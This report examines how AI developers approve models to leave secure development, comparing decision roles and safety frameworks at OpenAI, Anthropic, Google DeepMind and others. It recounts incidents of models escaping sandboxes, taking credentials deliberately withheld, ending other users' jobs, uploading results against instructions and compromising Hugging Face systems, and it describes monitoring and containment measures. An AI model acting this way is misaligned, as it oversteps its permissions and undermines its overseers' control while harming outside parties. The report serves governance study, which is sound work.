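# Who inside an AI developer decides that a model is fit to leave secure development

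## What it means for a model to leave secure development

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train large general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The developer first trains and tests a new model in a secure environment, on isolated computers that few people can use and that should give the model very little access to anything outside them. The developer's own staff then begin to use the model in their work. Next, a few chosen outsiders get access, followed in many cases by the public. Some developers also publish the model itself as a file that anyone may download.

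Each stage can end in a gate, where someone must approve the model before it moves to wider use. A developer therefore makes several release decisions about the same model, possibly through different people and on different evidence. The gate before general release is familiar because a product launch follows it. The gate between the secure environment and staff use is the hardest to see from outside because a model can pass it without any public event.

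A developer publishes its rules on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, in a safety framework. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the model evaluation group METR, covers twelve such policies. Nine of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI's framework has two, High and Critical. A model needs strong safeguards before release if it is High, and during development too if it is Critical, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attacks on such targets given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)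 announced the first model at that level. When a developer launches a model, it usually also publishes a system card, which reports the tests, risks and safeguards. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their makers' intentions) from very low to low.

### The route from training to the public

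Even in the secure environment, a model in training may run code and use software tools, sometimes with a connection to internal or outside networks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, is unusually specific about the safeguards. Code that the model writes must run in a sandbox, an isolated computing space. Network controls should ensure that one breach does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as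 the activity being monitored.

While a model is in secure development, only the people who train and test it can reach it, and the developer can still undo most things by stopping a training run or retiring the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had never publicly named the model.

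The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Depending on the company's rules, that may mean one team or the entire staff. The bigger change is in what the model can reach. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, the company opened an early version to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a one-day internal review. Anthropic came to use the model heavily for coding and generating data. Such work can bring a model into contact with the company's code, its internal services and the material that goes into later models.

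Approval to leave secure development applies to a particular version of a model. Training produces a series of snapshots, and staff had been working with earlier ones for weeks before the final one, which most of the test results in the Mythos Preview card describe.

A developer can reverse an internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for very long tasks after it repeatedly worked around restrictions. OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. But the effects of a model's actions can outlast its access. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest in training small language models. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's chat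 service, but the contest rules asked entrants to upload them to a public site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then uploaded its results. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

The developer next gives the model to selected outsiders, some to test it and some to use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government bodies, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In April it also opened the model to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing that restricts them to cybersecurity work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that researchers outside the programme had to use public models. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners, The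 Next Web reported. From this stage on, the model can act on systems that its developer does not run, so the risk depends heavily on what partners connect it to. Anthropic urged its partners to keep Mythos Preview out of settings where a reckless action would be hard to reverse. Anthropic can still cut off a partner's access, because partners use a hosted model and don't have their own copy.

General release opens the model to anyone with an account. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and redirect them to a less capable model.

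Even a release this wide could be reversed. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching them off for every customer. On June 30, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that it would start restoring access the next day. But switching a model off does not undo what users have already done with it or erase what competitors have copied. Anthropic had built a further classifier against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

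Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, the developer cannot recall them or shut the model down. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model this way. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, modify it and connect it to whatever they like. They can also get past its built-in safeguards by training it further or by finding prompts that defeat them. Publishing the weights is the only step out of secure development that a developer cannot reverse even in part, yet *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for when to take it.

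Models do not always follow this order. Anthropic let some outside pilot users try early versions of Mythos Preview during development, and the model never reached general release.

### How long the public does not know

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it on April 7. The starting date comes from the system card, which Anthropic published on the day of the announcement. An outsider who wanted to question the decision to open the model to staff would have learned of it 42 days late.

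Other cases are harder to date. GPT-4 spent about six months inside OpenAI before its launch. METR had GPT-5 for three weeks before release, but OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Three weeks is therefore a minimum for GPT-5's time inside the company, and doesn't establish a sharp fall from GPT-4's six months.

Developers sometimes disclose concerns about a model's capabilities before releasing it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI made the disclosure within a day of reaching that conclusion. This was a choice about one model, and it came after evaluation had begun.

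Some models may never leave the company. Stix and colleagues argue that a model able to do AI research could be worth more to its developer as a private tool than as a product, since selling it would also help competitors. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half thought that labs would keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small, and the public did get a Mythos-class model about two months after the Mythos Preview announcement. But the launches outsiders can see are weak evidence here, because they exclude any model that stays inside the company.

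### Why a model with no customers still carries risk

A model may be dangerous even if nobody outside the company can use it. Stix and colleagues argue that internal use removes some of the protections that exist because of customers. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable, so there is pressure to weaken them for internal work. The company also has less commercial reason to test a model thoroughly before staff use it than before customers do. Yet the model may get permissions that no customer would have. It might be able to change the company's code, use its computing clusters, or help build the systems that train and oversee its successor.

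In 2025 much of this was conjecture, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little public evidence. The Mythos Preview card supplied some. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked it to end one evaluation job, the model also ended every other user's similar jobs. In several other cases it searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that staff had deliberately kept from it, including some for messaging and source code. Anthropic believes the model was using unacceptable means to finish its assigned tasks, with no separate hidden goal, and that the risk was manageable. It also acknowledges that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

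Delaney and colleagues count an employee who misuses, steals or tampers with an internal model as a risk, alongside a model that misbehaves on its own. Either could sabotage safety research or corrupt the training of later models, and the damage might compound for a long time before anyone noticed. Laws in California and New York now require developers to address risks from internal use.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively" in definitions of internal deployment, because it excludes models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, but are also available to the public. They would classify models by the tasks they perform. This seems right for measuring risk, because a public launch doesn't reduce the permissions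 a model holds inside the company. Apollo's definition is more useful for locating a gate, because it identifies the period when only staff have a model.

There is also a good argument for letting staff use a model early. OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that it caught the failures of its long-running model through limited, monitored use. Anthropic likewise saw the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview only once staff were using it. Some of the evidence for giving staff access can therefore be gathered only after they have it, which makes the terms of those first weeks (how many people, which permissions, how quickly someone can shut off access) about as important as the approval itself.

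### Containment, theft and safe use

Discussions of whether an unreleased model is "secure" tend to run together three questions that can have different answers for the same model.

Containment concerns whether a model can, through its own actions, reach machines, networks or accounts that nobody meant it to have. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape its sandbox and send the researcher a message. The model did both, using an exploit that gave it broad internet access, and then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. The sandbox failed to contain the model, but the weights were on a separate system with much stricter protection, and the model showed no ability to reach them.

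Weight security aims to prevent unauthorized copying of a model's weights, whether by an outside hacker, an employee or the model itself. The result of such a theft resembles publication of the weights, and whoever holds the copy can train the safeguards away. Even strong weight security does little to stop a model that appears contained from damaging internal systems through its legitimate access.

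Whether a model is safe to use depends on who is using it and for what. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was, by almost every measure it had, the best aligned model it had trained, meaning the one that behaved most as Anthropic intended. It still decided against general release because the model's skill at finding software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. Since then, Anthropic has released models in two versions for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one version for the public, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and another, called Mythos, that organisations working in those fields can apply to use.

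Safety frameworks have covered these questions unevenly. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for safeguards on deployment, and eleven provide for weight security. METR's nine common elements do not include containment inside the developer's own systems, although some policies touch on it under other headings. A developer could therefore meet commitments on theft and customer misuse while its staff worked with a poorly contained model. Practice has changed since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats weight security and sandboxing as separate items, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment.

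## Who recommends, who decides and who oversees at each developer

Approving a model involves three roles, which companies describe differently. A recommending body examines the evidence about a model and advises on what to do with it, but its advice alone cannot move the model forward or stop it. The deciding person or body gives the last approval that the company's rules require before the model moves on. An overseeing body learns about these decisions and can question how people make them, but does not have to approve each one.

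The roles are easiest to tell apart by what happens when someone does not act. A model stays in secure development until the decider approves the move, which then goes ahead unless the overseer intervenes. The effect of a missing recommendation depends on the company. At OpenAI, for example, the decider may go ahead without one.

Verbs such as "oversees" in company documents can mislead readers about who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI writes that its advisory group "oversees" its safety framework, meaning that the group maintains the rules and checks that staff follow them, but it only makes recommendations on the release of particular models. At Anthropic, one officer oversees how staff carry out the company's policy and also takes part in decisions about models.

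A formally defined role is weak evidence that the people in it are independent. Their independence depends more on who appoints them, who can remove them, and whether they also answer for the product's success. An adviser who has to sell a model as well as judge it has a reason to find the evidence reassuring, and may not notice that influence.

### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has an appendix on who does what. OpenAI plans to revise this version.

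The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI describes as an internal, cross-functional group of company leaders, makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, which OpenAI presents as a way to keep some experience in the group while bringing in fresh views. The one-year term also lets leadership remove a difficult member by not reappointing them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects the post to rotate. The framework does not list the members, set the group's size or restrict which departments they come from, so product executives could hold seats.

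The group first reviews a Capabilities Report, in which staff compile the results of automated tests. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the planned protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or different terms of deployment. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The listed options do not include recommending against deployment outright, although the group could presumably come close by proposing conditions that nobody can yet meet.

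The group decides some matters rather than only advising on them. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and are the basis for the tests. It also makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. This second power gets little attention but seems important, because if the group rules that a model falls outside the framework, nobody has to write a Capabilities Report and leadership never receives a recommendation to accept or reject.

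At OpenAI, the decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or a designee, who accepts any remaining risk and decides whether to deploy. Leadership also provides the staff and money to carry out the framework. There is some sense in combining these roles, since someone who can order a delay should also be able to fund the safeguards it is for. But the CEO is also responsible for OpenAI's revenue and competitive position, and the framework does not prevent the CEO from designating an executive who has a product to launch. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but does not commit to naming the person who made them.

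Leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework itself. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as its advice on a model. The CEO or designee therefore picks the advisers, receives their advice, and decides both on models and on changes to the rules under which they advise.

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI promises the committee visibility into the process, and the committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board may also reverse a decision. The framework leaves out who sits on the committee, who chooses its members, and whether they see a recommendation before leadership acts on it.

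The framework also covers significant agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI will also pick a snapshot for review during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before external release. For a model with High cyber capability, the framework calls for strong safeguards against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment". It does not define "large-scale" or require SAG review of every model before the first employees use it.

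### OpenAI's framework for regulators

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

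The newer framework also covers smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework, which concerns harms on the order of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one includes the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025. A model can therefore raise concerns under the regulatory document that fall outside the company's own framework.

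The *Frontier Governance Framework* names more officers than the older document, but it gives them a role in amending the text, not a formal vote on releasing models. The SAG, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may all propose updates. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates the document needs. On releases, OpenAI writes only that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, and may be deployed. It does not name the approver, and it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the details.

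The document does add the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, as overseers of systemic risk for EU purposes. In the United States, a different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with the Californian law. Material changes to the document go to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI describes here as a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. OpenAI does not explain who appoints the Irish directors. A parent company usually appoints its subsidiary's directors, so the second board may add less independence than it seems to.

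The regulatory framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It also applies "in some cases", which OpenAI does not specify, to internal models where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The long-running model that OpenAI paused posed this kind of risk.

### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate, under version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8. They also decide on any development or deployment plans that follow from the assessment. The RSO is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The post has existed since the policy's first version in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

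Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). No standing committee makes a recommendation. Anthropic does not disclose who picks the experts or whether they must come from outside the team that built the model.

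Anthropic's arrangement and OpenAI's have different weaknesses. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the final Risk Report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance see a version with very few, so many people could criticize a poor argument. But no group has to make a collective recommendation, so if the CEO and the RSO set aside a serious criticism, it may look like one comment among many. To do the same, OpenAI's leadership would have to reject formal advice, though from a body that it appointed.

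The RSO both helps write the policy and applies it. The officer proposes changes with the CEO, interprets the policy where it is unclear, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer also makes sure that the work has enough resources and receives reports that colleagues have broken the rules. The policy has no provision on who appoints the RSO, how long they serve or who can remove them.

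Past holders of the post have also had large roles in building the technology. According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who stayed on as chief technology officer. A company would expect its head of internal audit to be far more separate from the work under review. The advantage of seniority is that a co-founder can probably disagree with the CEO at less personal risk than a mid-level safety manager could.

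Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust oversee these decisions. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, choosing trustees with no financial stake in the company and giving them the power to elect some of its directors. The trustees select their own successors. After approving a Risk Report, the CEO and the RSO must promptly send the board and the Trust the report, their decisions and the internal feedback. The board also approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust, which gives the board more control over the rules than OpenAI's board has under the Preparedness Framework. In April 2026, Anthropic added a requirement to brief the Trust regularly and gave it a role in outside review (Anthropic, 2026).

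In one situation, Anthropic's board and the Trust decide as well as oversee. Anthropic may argue that a model is acceptable largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

### What Anthropic changed after version 2

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the CEO and the RSO already decided jointly. The policy's first revision, in October 2024, expanded the RSO's duties. It also moved away from having the board approve tests in advance, because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical.

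Under version 2.2, staff tested any model that was notably more capable than the last fully tested one and wrote a Capability Report, which had to argue that the model was still far enough from any dangerous threshold. The CEO and the RSO judged the argument and decided any questions about deployment. If staff could not make that argument, the model needed stronger protections, and staff wrote a Safeguards Report on them for the same two officers to judge. If the officers chose to deploy, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust "before moving forward".

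Anthropic replaced this procedure in version 3.0, as part of a rewrite that it attributed to the difficulty of acting alone while competitors carried on. Under the current text, the company tells the board and the Trust promptly after a decision is approved, but it may act on the decision before telling them. The earlier procedure also gave them no vote, but it gave them a chance to object before the company acted.

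A less obvious change, in the reports' scope and timing, may matter more. A Capability Report covered one model and preceded a decision about it. A Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, and Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than with each release. Anthropic can therefore release a new model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis of it. The RSO also still has a general duty to approve relevant deployment decisions. But the full sequence of expert drafting, internal criticism and joint approval applies to the Risk Report, and Anthropic has not written down an equivalent for a single model.

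The rules for internal models are looser still. Anthropic must include an internal model in a Risk Report if it determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in an earlier report. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this test. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses risks well beyond any it has publicly analysed. The next Risk Report must also explain how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

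That is a useful check on past decisions, but staff may have had the model for months by then. The RSO's duty to approve "relevant" deployments may cover giving staff their first access to a model, though the policy does not state this explicitly. Version 3.0 took effect on the day staff got Mythos Preview, but it does not name anyone as responsible for the kind of one-day review that preceded their access.

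The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. To comply with California's law, Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

### Google DeepMind

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. Experts review each launch against the company's AI principles. Applications built on a model go through other channels, including central risk reviews and forums for specific application types, so a new Gemini model and a Chrome feature that uses it can have different approvers.

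Google's description of the forum omits who sits on it, who appoints them and how they settle disagreements. Outsiders cannot tell from it whether the people who run Gemini as a product also vote on its release. A forum may make it harder for one impatient executive to push a model through, but it also leaves no single person clearly accountable for a bad decision.

The most senior body in the report is the AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The council makes recommendations to both groups about the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Its recommendations cover topics from technical safety to support for ambitious science. The council is an overseer only in a loose sense, because Google describes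 its work as addressing long-term questions, not individual releases. Its management members are also responsible for how Google's products perform.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) contains the company's rules on severe risks. Google DeepMind writes many of its key judgments in the first person plural. For example, a model that has reached a dangerous capability is acceptable if "we assess" that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. According to a footnote, "the appropriate governance function" can accept the risk of a limited external deployment, such as to a few trusted testers, without the full capability assessment that would normally come first.

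An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall but calls its new governance section thin. It also criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. An earlier version of the framework, from February 2025, listed three councils as examples of bodies that would approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous capability: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council.

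How far the framework applies inside the company depends on the type of risk. If a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. For risks from misalignment or the model's ability to do AI research, the requirement also covers "high-risk internal deployment". The framework calls for protecting the weights in both cases. It would therefore not, by itself, prevent Google's staff from working with a model that is highly skilled at hacking before anyone had approved its safeguards against misuse.

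### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and DeepSeek

Several other developers described these roles more briefly in policies published in 2025, before California's law took effect. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, research and product teams review the risk that remains after safeguards, and a wider group of reviewers joins them where needed. A leadership team then approves the model or asks for more tests or protections. Product teams therefore help judge the evidence on models they may want to launch. Meta did not name the members of the leadership team. Its rules also apply inside the company. A model that Meta rates as high risk stays with a core research team, and Meta stops developing a model that it rates as critical risk.

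Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, a written case for deployment goes to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme. They or their delegates make the final decision, and the framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight. This assigns the decision to a governance role rather than to the CEO, although the officers may also have commercial duties. Microsoft also committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

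Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, deals mainly with models that cross a dangerous threshold. When a model crosses one, the evaluation team reports this to the senior vice president over the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes the go or no-go decision. The senior vice president has a stake in the launch, but the chief security officer and legal counsel get the same report, so senior leadership doesn't have to rely on that executive to hear about the result.

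xAI, now SpaceXAI, planned in its August 2025 framework to give each major area of risk an "owner" responsible for reducing it. The framework did not specify who approves a release. An owner of this kind manages a risk over time, which differs from having the authority to let a model out or keep it in.

None of the twelve policies in METR's comparison comes from a Chinese developer. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without publishing a framework that names who approves its models.

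### The disclosed roles side by side

The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI reflect their 2025 frameworks, and the entry for DeepSeek reflects the release of R1.

| Developer | Recommends | Decides | Oversees | Covers internal deployment as well as release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or the CEO's designee | Safety and Security Committee of the board; for EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland | Partly: significant internal agents, large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability, and development of Critical models |
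| Anthropic | Unnamed internal experts, with comments from colleagues | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer; in one case also the board and the Trust | Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Partly: internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed expert reviewers | Launch Review forum | AGI Futures Council, on long-term questions | Partly: high-risk internal deployment, for AI research and misalignment risks |
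| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not disclosed | Yes: limits on internal access and on development |
| Microsoft | Staff who prepare the case for deployment | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Board of directors, with internal audit | Partly: a commitment to pause development |
| Amazon | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
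| xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people least involved with the product are also the least involved in decisions about individual models. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group see the detailed evidence on a model, but the person they advise appoints them. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the outcome, but they ordinarily see a Risk Report only after the CEO and the RSO have approved it.

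The people with the technical knowledge and access to secrets needed to judge a model are mostly employees, and part-time trustees or directors could not study every version. Still, a company could give its advisers more independence without hiring anyone new. For instance, OpenAI's board could appoint the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic could require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent before anyone removed the Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither company's framework includes such a rule.

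OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each extend their rules to internal models that meet some description, such as "significant" or "high-risk". Someone therefore has to classify a model before the recommender, decider or overseer has a role in its use by staff. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this in unclear cases. Anthropic writes that "we have determined" whether a model qualifies, which leaves open who makes the determination and whether they do so before staff begin to use the model.

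## The conditions a model must meet before it leaves the secure environment

An exit criterion is a condition that must hold before a model leaves the secure environment or moves to wider use. At OpenAI and Anthropic, one or two executives make most of the final decisions, so it matters a good deal what they must establish first. Developers have disclosed four kinds of criteria: a capability result, a behaviour result, a safeguard in place, and time spent in restricted use.

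A capability result is a finding about what a model can do, such as whether it can break into well-defended computer systems. Its main role is to determine which other conditions the model must meet. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI rated High but below Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore released them with the safeguards it had already built for the GPT-5.6 versions, while Astra, which was Critical, needed new ones. A low result can also exempt a model from further testing. OpenAI did not test Luna separately for Critical biological ability because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High.

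A behaviour result is a finding about what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity. A model might be able to hack a server and still leave it alone when it gets stuck on a task. Developers want to know how a model tends to behave before they connect it to internal systems, but a behaviour result is harder to trust than a capability result. Breaking into a test server shows that a model can do it, whereas a model that leaves the server alone may act differently in another setting, or may have guessed that it was in a test.

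Some conditions require safeguards around the model, such as an isolated network, encrypted weights or a monitor that can stop a run. These are probably the easiest conditions to verify, because staff can check whether a computing cluster has a route to the internet, for example, without knowing how the model behaves. It is harder to check whether a safeguard will hold against a model that is better at finding software flaws than the people who built the safeguard.

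During a period of restricted use, a small group works with the model before more people get access. This produces evidence from real work but also creates some exposure. Requiring a set number of days is a weak condition by itself, because the time only helps if someone is watching and has decided beforehand what would stop the expansion.

### What High and Critical require at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model with High capability before deploying it. For a model with Critical capability, the company must also do this during development, so the requirement applies even if the model is never deployed.

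The definitions help explain why the rule starts earlier for Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, whereas a Critical one could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. The danger from a High model comes mostly from the people who might use it, so a gate at deployment addresses most of it, but a Critical model could do severe damage without a malicious user. In its September 1 post, OpenAI named two routes to severe cyber harm, misuse by attackers and unauthorized actions by the model itself, and noted that the second applies inside the company as well as outside.

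The rule leaves a lot to judgment. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". If a model reaches Critical before the safeguards are ready, development presumably has to wait. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause at that point.

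Another problem is that the stricter rule applies only after somebody has found that a model is Critical, which requires running it. A model could therefore have Critical abilities for days or weeks before tests reveal them, in an environment that its developer built for a High model. To be safe, the environment would have to suit the most capable model that training might plausibly produce, but OpenAI's stated rule does not require that.

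### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a version of this problem in July 2026, with models other than Astra. It was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had instructed them to target.

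An exit criterion depends on the model staying inside until someone decides it has met the condition. In this incident, the models reached the outside world while OpenAI was still measuring them, without anyone approving it. OpenAI had also not yet rated any model Critical, the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development.

Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The model versions under evaluation lacked those safeguards because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. With refusals and filters switched off, containment depended almost entirely on isolation, and the tests measured hacking, the skill a model could use to break that isolation.

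OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on July 21 and said the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review of what had gone wrong. Outside advisers took part in the review, including the security company CrowdStrike, and OpenAI arranged a separate assessment by METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI's posts in August and September about pausing and resuming work do not mention the committee.

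### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

In response, OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a more limited and secure form. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed more changes first.

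OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, which can involve running code and using tools on a very large scale. During the pause, the company hardened its research environments, attacked them in tests, and extended its monitoring to more of the work. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

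Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company's explanations of the pause differ somewhat. It told reporters on August 18 that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underlined their urgency. Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused some training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had already planned some of the work and the incident brought it forward.

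OpenAI's account seems to describe the two weeks as the time the work took, rather than as a criterion of the fourth kind, a fixed period that had to pass. It lists what staff did during the pause but no condition that had to be met for it to end, so outsiders cannot tell whether training resumed because the environment had met a standard or because the company judged that it had waited long enough.

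OpenAI came closer to stating conditions for the largest run. It wanted to train and evaluate at a smaller scale first to assess the model's behaviour, check that the safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. These checks applied to creating a model, well before anyone would ask whether to release it.

### The new security bar

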